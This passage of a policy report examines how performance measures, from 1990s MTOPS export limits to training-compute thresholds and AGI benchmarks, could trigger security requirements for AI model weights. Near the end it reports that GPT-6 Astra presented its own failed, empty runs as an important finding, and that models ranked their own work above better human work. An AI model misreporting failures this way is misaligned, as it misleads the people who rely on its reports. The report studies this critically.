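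The controls don't fully explain that gap, because the Soviet microelectronics industry was weak for other reasons too. The controls also had unusual advantages. American companies made almost all of the world's few supercomputers. These machines needed special cooling and regular visits from the maker's technicians, who could see what the customer was doing. CoCom's members also agreed on who the enemy was. After the Cold War they no longer did, and CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves every licensing decision to the individual member.

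Controls could also push a country into building its own machines. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it. Indian engineers, tired of the restrictions and the high prices, began linking ordinary commercial processors. By 1992 they had built the Param 8600, with a peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second, and they later sold Param machines to Russia, Germany and Canada, among others.

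The US government had to decide which computers to control because factories in many countries were producing millions of personal computers that nobody could track. In 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of them from export controls. For supercomputers, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, at first by listing the ten or so fastest models by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS.

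### What MTOPS measured

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. To rate a computer, an exporter took the number of operations each processor could perform in a second, adjusted it for the length of the numbers involved, and added up the processors. For numbers W bits long, the adjustment was

1/3 + W/96

so an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two thirds. If the processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each additional one as three quarters. A computer with four processors of 500 MTOPS each would therefore score 500 + 3 × 375 = 1,625 MTOPS.

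The MTOPS score came entirely from the hardware's specifications, so two officials with the same manual would get the same number. The term "near-AGI" lacks that consistency. Limits on China's use of rented AI chips now rely on a similar measure, total processing performance.

### A limit that doubled every year

In the early 1990s a computer bound for most destinations needed a license above 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of a personal computer with an Intel 486 chip. Stricter safeguards applied to supercomputers, which the Commerce Department defined in 1992 as anything above 195 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced this system with different limits for different countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, sets out the four tiers:

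- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan: no license at any speed.
- Tier 2, including South Korea and most of Latin America: a license above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan: a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones.
- Tier 4, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea: a virtual embargo.

The main limits for supercomputers, and later for civilian buyers in Tier 3, rose as follows.

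| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

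Dates from 1999 on are announcement dates. The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, from 195 to 190,000, doubling about once a year. Those two figures come from different rules, but the Tier 3 limit alone rose by an average of 73 percent a year between 1996 and 2002. The Tier 3 limit for military buyers started at 2,000 and more than doubled each year on average.

The limit rose faster than chips improved. Chips that double in speed every 18 months get about 100 times faster in ten years, which leaves nearly a factor of ten to explain. Looser policy accounted for part of that, and computers with more processors for another part. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the figure of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By then officials were fitting the limit to products that companies wanted to sell.

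The limit also moved in jerks. It stood still for three and a half years and then went up five times in 30 months.

### How the Stanford studies chose a limit

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that anyone could repeat. They started from three premises that have to hold if controls on fast computers are to make sense:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need such computers, and without them people can solve the problems badly or not at all.
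2. Some hostile countries have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two is false, there is no reason for controls. If the third is false, controls may be desirable but they won't work.

The third premise sets the limit's lower bound at the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control. Goodman and colleagues listed what makes a machine hard to track: small size, a low entry price, thousands of units in use, sales through dealers, easy upgrades, and age, because owners resell old machines. Their main example was the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later expand it to as many as 36 processors. The company might know where the machine was without knowing how many processors it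 now had.

They assumed that exports of a computer can no longer be controlled about two years after it first ships. This put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The first premise gives the upper bound. Goodman and colleagues asked people who ran military computing projects for the smallest computer that would do the job, and looked up its MTOPS rating. They combined the answers with Defense Department data on about 600 research and testing projects. Many of these needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so no workable limit could protect them. But some of the more demanding uses fell into two clusters:

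- At around 7,000 MTOPS were the development of acoustic sensors, radar imaging, and a system that lets ships search for targets by infrared.
- At 10,000 MTOPS and above were weather forecasts precise enough for military operations, data processing for drones, and simulations of nuclear blasts by countries that had test data.

A government should set its limit just below such a cluster, because a limit just above one gives up a whole group of military uses for few extra sales. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would give up very little, but raising it further to 10,000 would give up the first cluster. The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 that the government adopted in 1996 fit this analysis closely.

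The method can also be used to decide when to end export controls. The lower bound rises every year, while the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Once the lower bound exceeds what every important use needs, no limit would help. Goodman and colleagues thought that the lower bound had already passed the needs of most military uses or would do so before 2000. They recommended a review at least once a year.

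The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Fast computers had many military uses, but it had become hard to find a use that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

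### What the auditors objected to

GAO found two serious gaps in the 1995 study. First, it gave no empirical evidence that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable. Its estimates of how many units would be difficult to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it called the cost of control intolerable without estimating it. Second, it described American military uses of fast computers but did not assess what China or Russia could do with them, although the government had asked for this. The administration did not do its own threat assessment either. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers in Tier 3, when the study they relied on put the lower bound at least twice as high.

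On the first point, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the study before a Senate subcommittee in September 1998. *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' record of the hearing, records him saying that companies had given the authors sales data in confidence, so they could not publish it. This may well be true, but it meant outsiders could not check a method whose main attraction was that anyone could repeat it. On the second point, the study's principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically, and the study had recommended that it start.

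Reinsch and GAO also disagreed about what makes a technology available. GAO asked whether China could buy comparable computers from foreign makers without restriction, and found that it mostly couldn't above 2,000 MTOPS. Reinsch accepted that answer but said GAO had asked the wrong question, because American companies had sold thousands of such machines around the world and China could buy them second-hand. GAO's findings give him some support. Some manufacturers had reported dealers as the final users of their computers, and one listed the purpose of several sales as "resale". But government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any hostile country had upgraded an American computer past the legal limit.

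Reinsch admitted that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then what mattered for security. He thought starting with security was pointless for ordinary computers. People could design nuclear weapons on an office computer, so selling office computers did harm national security, but nobody could do anything about it.

A study that the Energy Department finished in June 1998 shows that a computer's speed alone was a poor guide to how much it would help a nuclear weapons program. A country new to nuclear weapons could design simple ones on personal computers. Faster machines would help China's program most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just carried out nuclear tests, and the data from them meant that both countries could now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The danger of a given computer had therefore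 changed within a month without any change in its MTOPS rating.

### Diversions to Russia and China

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for finding out whether a buyer in Tier 3 was civilian or military. In China, many state-owned companies had close ties to the army, and exporters often couldn't tell the difference without intelligence that only the U.S. government had. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licenses.

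Some computers reached places that the export controls were meant to keep them from. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and came back to the United States in November 1997.

Congress responded that year by requiring exporters to give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Commerce Department then had to visit every such computer after delivery. Reinsch complained that 20 visits could cost $30,000 to $40,000, and that his staff had to check machines that a trusted supplier had serviced two weeks earlier. Staff could confirm that a computer was still there, but its owner could easily hide what it was being used for.

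In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published its findings on technology transfers to China. The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for work on nuclear weapons. It also found that Chinese users were linking slower computers together to get more power, and that China had resisted inspections. It recommended an annual threat assessment, and lower performance limits on computer exports to China if the Chinese government didn't cooperate.

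But the Select Committee also listed what else China needed before the computers could do much for its armed forces, including software, weapons test data and reliable production. Reinsch had told the Senate much the same, though he drew the opposite conclusion. If computers are only one of several necessary things in short supply, withholding them may slow a weapons program without stopping it. Whether that is worth the lost sales depends on how long the delay is, and neither side had an estimate of that.

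### Why the measure failed

Mass production weakened the export controls the most. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In 1995 the two clusters of military uses had started at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so the public could now buy computing power that the government had treated as a strategic asset.

Buyers who couldn't get a license for one fast computer could also link many slower ones that needed no license. These clusters were good at problems that split into independent parts, such as image analysis. They were poor at some other tasks, although networks kept getting faster. In one weather prediction test, a group of workstations joined by an ordinary office network took four times as long as a single Cray processor, and using more than eight workstations helped little.

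MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a single computer could do. It barely reflected how fast a machine could move data between its processors and memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed. One large parallel computer ran at only 40 to 50 percent of its peak speed when it processed radar images. On signals from the newest towed sonar arrays, that kind of machine would have reached about 10 percent of its peak. Two computers with the same MTOPS score could therefore differ severalfold in military value.

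By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had called for an end to MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he couldn't simply drop them because the 1997 law's requirements used MTOPS. A year later the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to need a license. The House voted down a repeal in May 2003, by 217 to 207.

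The Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure of computer performance, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006. The measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, and it gives specialized vector processors three times the weight of ordinary ones. It therefore distinguishes supercomputers from groups of office computers better, but it still measures theoretical speed.

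Defenders of the controls made a fairly modest case. A hostile country that had to get its computers secretly paid more, waited longer and had to manage without the maker's support. MTOPS was crude, but it gave everyone a common standard, and nobody had proposed a better one that covered every kind of machine. Goodman and colleagues thought a low limit might also be useful just as a signal to look at a sale more closely. These points are reasonable, and the last is the most useful for AI, because a rough measure does less harm when it prompts a review than when it decides the outcome.

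### Applying the three premises to model weights

The computer export controls are a precedent for using a general measure to decide when restrictions apply, but they don't show that general advantage is a good reason to impose them. Officials measured general performance, but they justified the controls by particular military uses, such as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and hunting submarines. They never argued that a computer was strategic because it made a country's whole economy more productive. Economic usefulness counted in favor of selling a computer, since the sales paid for the next generation of American machines.

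An official could still use this method for AI models. She could list important military and economic tasks, find the weakest model that does each one well enough, and see whether the tasks cluster at some level of ability. If they do, she has a reason to set the threshold just below the cluster. If they are spread evenly, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. She would have to repeat the exercise often, because users learn to get more out of the same model, just as programmers learned to solve the same problem on a smaller computer.

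The premise that there are countries able to use the technology holds more clearly for AI than it did for computers in 1995, since China already runs very large models of its own. But GAO's complaint still applies, because the value of a stolen model depends on what else the thief has, and an official can't learn that by testing the model.

**Features that make control possible.** Here weights differ most from computers, in both directions.

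| What affects control | Fast computers in the 1990s | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a desktop box to a machine with its own cooling system | A few terabytes, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place |
| Number of copies | Up to several thousand, in many countries | As few as the company chooses to keep |
| Sales | The maker had to ship the machine to earn money from it | The company can sell access and keep the file |
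| Upgrades | The owner adds processors | The owner trains the model further or runs more copies |
| Inspection | Needs a foreign government's permission | Can happen in the company's own data centers |
| After a failure | The machine may come back | Nobody can take the copies back |

The middle rows of the table support controlling model weights. Export controls on computers set the government against companies that needed foreign customers, and about half of the computers made in the United States went abroad. A company that guards its weights can keep its foreign customers without having to trust a dealer in Hong Kong with its most valuable product.

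The first and last rows matter more. An export control can be useful even if some computers get through, because a weapons laboratory that receives five of the 100 computers it wanted has much less computing power. But if a company defeats 95 of 100 attempts to steal its weights, the thief still has the weights and can make as many copies as it has chips to run. Computer export controls counted as a success if they merely slowed rivals down. The defense of weights has to hold nearly every time, so the argument leads to state-grade security rather than a licensing office.

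The Stanford method also has to change because a general-capability threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of ability, while the lower bound for weights, roughly the best model a rival can build or download, keeps rising. Goodman and colleagues thought a new computer stayed controllable for about two years. With China six to nine months behind, a model stays out of reach for less than half as long. A threshold set at a fixed level will at first cover only the best models, but within a year or so it will require SL4 for models that a rival already has. If officials raise the threshold to keep up, it will show only that a model is better than the rival's, and no longer mark the point at which a model becomes strategic.

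The same rule can use a fixed limit to decide when protection starts and a moving one to decide when it ends. The government has already tried to control exports of model weights by the computation used to train them, so training computation is a candidate for the fixed limit. Whatever the government chooses, the history of MTOPS is a strong argument for keeping the number out of the statute. If a limit has to double every year and each update takes six months, the new limit is about 30 percent too low on the day it takes effect.

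## Using training compute as the trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. When governments began writing rules for frontier models in 2023, they needed to define which models the rules covered in terms a company's lawyers could apply, and most governments chose training compute.

### A number that companies know in advance

A company can count its training compute in two ways. One starts from the model. For a language model, a good approximation is

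operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

because the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict each token of text, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore takes about 10^26 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens.

Training compute can also be calculated from the chips used. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 30,000 H100s take a little over three months to do 10^26 operations. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. An inspector can compare the two counts, so a company that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both its engineering records and its chip logs.

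A company also knows how much compute a model will use before training ends, because it has to reserve the chips. California's law covers a developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. This early warning is compute's main advantage over tests of ability, which can't be run until the model exists.

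Compute also used to be a good guide to ability. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell by about 11 percent each time training compute rose tenfold, provided that the model and its training data grew too. By outside estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, and GPT-4 was better at almost everything.

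### Where governments drew the line

| Rule | Line | What a company must do above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Report its training plans, safety tests and protection of the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | Get a license to export closed weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
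| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish how it handles catastrophic risks | In force |

The EU's compute threshold comes closest to a test of general capability. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. But the resulting duties are mostly about hazards, and the law requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which officials could easily interpret differently.

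California's law also addresses hazards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule from the export control bureau, BIS, was mostly about chips, but it also added what the Federal Register describes as a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. A company needed a license to send such weights abroad if it had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, with exceptions for the closest US allies.

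The rule did not restrict open models because BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open model. This exemption would have released older models from control without a change to the rule.

The rule also set security requirements. Foreign data centers had to meet strict federal standards for cloud security to get a general authorization to receive large numbers of American chips, and companies that stored controlled weights abroad had to protect them. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three paragraphs of its data center requirements.

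These conditions would have done little to stop theft from the companies' main data centers. An export control applies when a company sends something abroad, so a company that kept its weights in Virginia did not have to improve their security. A security requirement for weights would have to cover domestic storage, where most of the valuable files are.

According to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), the administration's stated purpose was to increase American "security and economic strength". The administration cited the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and abuses such as mass surveillance. Its economic argument was about selling American technology abroad. As with MTOPS, officials measured general capacity but justified the control mainly by particular dangers, so the rule is not a precedent for treating a model as strategic because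 of its overall value.

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of it would have taken effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class access to chips. Neither complaint was about the 10^26 threshold, which was never tested in practice.

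### What happens to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of many tests into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and then looked at how the compute behind a given level of ability fell over time. They found that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a level of ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it takes

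10^26 ÷ 6^t

operations. After two years that is 1/36 of the original amount, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The table also shows the slower rate that Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024.

| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

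At the sixfold rate, the tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds equals only about 15 months of progress. If a model just reaches the American threshold today, an equally capable successor in early 2028 would just reach the European one.

Improvements in efficiency also weaken limits on chips. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data center rent roughly 760 H100s to Chinese companies. Those chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, but they could do 2.8 × 10^24 in three and a half months.

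The sixfold rate probably overstates how quickly a small developer can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 10 percent more efficient. If efficiency at the smaller scale improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, the same ability would take about 6 × 10^24 operations after two years, so the fixed line would still be 16 times too high.

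### The Claude models below 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published that December, gave evidence that this had already happened. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability.

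*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in many cases Anthropic trained models with considerably fewer than 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule, had it survived, would have left some of the world's best models uncontrolled, and the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order would have missed them too. The EU's lower threshold may catch most of them.

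The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold still covers the best models, at least for now. He also suggested that even with recent gains in efficiency, a developer might need about 10^26 operations to match the first Fable 5 model. But he had earlier guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models, and he now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. Outsiders can't reliably estimate training compute, so a regulator would need access to a company's records.

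A company can use a lot of compute even if a given training run is small. Based on the figures in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), a run of 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour would cost about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

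### Moving the line

One fix is to update the compute threshold regularly. California's law requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this as a guard against "scope creep". The law is meant for companies at the frontier, but more developers will cross 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold. However, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability would have to come down as training becomes more efficient. Before officials can say which way the threshold should move, they have to decide whether to guard the best models of the day or every model above a certain ability.

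To keep the compute threshold at a fixed level of ability at the sixfold rate, officials would have to halve it about every four and a half months. If they used that schedule and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years. It would also soon cover much smaller companies. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations costs about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour, and SL4 security could easily cost more than that. Many of the models above such a threshold would be weak because they were trained with old or inefficient methods.

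Some lawmakers prefer a threshold based on spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model. Accountants can check spending, but the cost of reaching a given ability falls even faster than the compute required, because the price of each operation falls too. The $100 million test is more durable, because a company at the frontier will probably keep spending heavily even if its individual training runs are cheap.

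### Counting more of the computation

Another way to fix a compute threshold is to count the compute that a narrow definition leaves out. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it with reinforcement learning, which can improve it a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Under a threshold that counted only pretraining compute, they would have been classed as nearly the same model.

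California already counts reinforcement learning and later modifications, which is easy to defend but doesn't solve the problem that Kaplan's figures show. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, so the models were below 10^26 even on the broader count.

Inference, the computation used to run a finished model, is harder to include in the trigger. Models often do better if they can reason for longer, so the same model may be more capable for an owner with more chips. But a company can't know how much inference a thief would use, and counting the company's own inference would mostly measure how popular the model is. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 500 trillion tokens of customers' requests would add up to 10^26 operations, whatever the requests were for.

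Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates a similar difficulty. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with much less training compute. If officials add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, every model distilled from a frontier model counts as a frontier model, even one that runs on a phone. If they don't, a company can use a huge model to train a strong successor that stays below the threshold. Each such choice also complicates the count and gives officials more room to disagree, so the measure gradually loses the consistency that made it attractive.

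Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favors rules that restrict a company's research compute as a whole. He uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

so doubling research compute while labor stays the same makes progress about 37 percent faster. A security rule could use this total as its trigger, and it would then cover a company's algorithmic secrets as well as its weights. But the total describes a company, so it can't show which of its models need SL4. A rich company would have to guard even its weakest model, or officials would need a second test to tell them apart.

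### Using compute as a first filter

The most promising fix is to use compute only to decide which models officials examine. A company planning a training run above the compute threshold would have to notify the government before starting, and the government would then test the model to decide what security it needs. The EU's presumption already works partly this way, since the company can contest it. Errors in the threshold would then do much less harm. If a weak model exceeds it, the company loses some time to testing but doesn't have to build state-grade security for a model that nobody would steal.

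The compute threshold can therefore be low. If officials want it to catch every model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models, and they expect to take two years to revise it, they should set it near 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They would also need the power to test an unusually capable model that falls below the threshold.

California may apply some rules to AI companies without any threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Universal rules are feasible for basic precautions, but few small developers could afford protection against foreign intelligence services.

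A compute filter gives officials time to prepare, but they still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether a model needs SL4 security. For that, they need follow-up tests that measure general ability accurately enough.

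## Using tests of general ability and paid work as the trigger

Companies usually want their models to score high on tests, but a company would have a reason to want a low score if a high one forced it to pay for state-grade security. It could run the test at a low effort setting, give the model poor tools, or leave on safeguards that make the model refuse part of the work. None of this would limit a thief, so a regulator has to test the model as a thief would use it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A thief would want the underlying model, so the regulator should test Mythos.

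### Definitions that grade AGI

One approach is to define AGI precisely and measure how close a model comes to it. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, published in 2023, sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the framework's six performance levels, which run from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, a system that outperforms everyone. Most of the levels in between correspond to percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system at least matches the median, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is a Virtuoso narrow system.

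An official who wrote the rule "hold any Competent AGI at SL4" would still have to choose the tasks, decide how many of them a system must handle to count as general, and decide who counts as a skilled adult. A model would meet the threshold much sooner if the list were mostly programming and mathematics than if it gave equal space to managing people and reading technical drawings. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) acknowledges that weak measurement makes it hard for policymakers to govern AI well. It proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match, as a basis for better tests.

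*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and others, already provides a way to score general ability. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's, and takes its list of ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability, such as mathematics, working memory or visual processing, counts for 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

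Because the score is an average, a model can make up for a complete lack of one ability with strength in others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area, and combines the same ten scores with a different kind of average:

score = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives more weight to the weakest abilities. Suppose a model scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 1 percent on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 90 percent, but the score falls to 63 percent as p approaches 0 and to 9 percent when p is −1. GPT-5's score drops from 57 percent to about 24 percent when averaged over a range of values of p.

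The better average depends on how a thief would use the model. One missing ability can make a model useless if it has to work alone, but a team of engineers can supply what it lacks, so the ordinary average is closer to its value when it works for them. Neither average was designed to measure strategic value, and both give hearing the same weight as mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, also finds that the ten abilities leave out acting autonomously and that the definition doesn't specify whether a model passes if it succeeds only when someone prompts it.

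People who have used the newest models still disagree about whether those models are AGI. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, called the later Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability, so the two men are probably applying different standards. Brockman also has a commercial interest in the answer.

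### Combined benchmark scores

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes no reference to AGI. Epoch AI builds it from the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, with the method that Ho and colleagues used to compare models over time. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the numbers that best fit this formula:

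expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the points. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high ability score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is about four months of progress. A score of 174 doesn't indicate what a model can do for an economy or an army. The index is better for measuring how far one model is ahead of another, so an official could use it to decide when protection may end, for example once an open model comes within two points of the protected one.

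A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher in software engineering. A rival that wanted a model to write drone software might therefore prefer Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

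GPT-6 Astra's overall score later changed from 166 to 169. Each score depends on all the results in the calculation, so new results can change a model's score even if the model has not changed. If the threshold had been 168, the same weights would have gone from SL3 to SL4. A rule that uses the index should specify which version counts.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that many benchmarks cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on benchmarks. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

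### Tests of paid work

A client's willingness to pay for a piece of work is direct evidence that it has economic value. Mazeika and colleagues used such evidence in the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had completed for pay, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. The index is the share of projects on which the agent's work was judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

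The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or six of the 240. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, equivalent to about 99 projects. It also reported about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, so models with similar ECI scores can have very different success rates on these projects.

With only 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3 percent is about six points either way, so a second set of similar projects could easily give 37 or 46 percent. If the threshold were 40 percent, two officials with different samples might reach opposite decisions. A sample of 1,000 projects would cut the margin to about three points. The regulator would also have to keep the projects secret, or companies could train on them.

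Freelance projects are a narrow sample of work because they come with complete instructions and rarely require knowing how a particular organization works. Epoch AI's researchers tested models on work that is harder in these ways, using tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. In October 2026 Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that a person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

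Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A second round in November had the same overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so a regulator couldn't save money by using them as graders.

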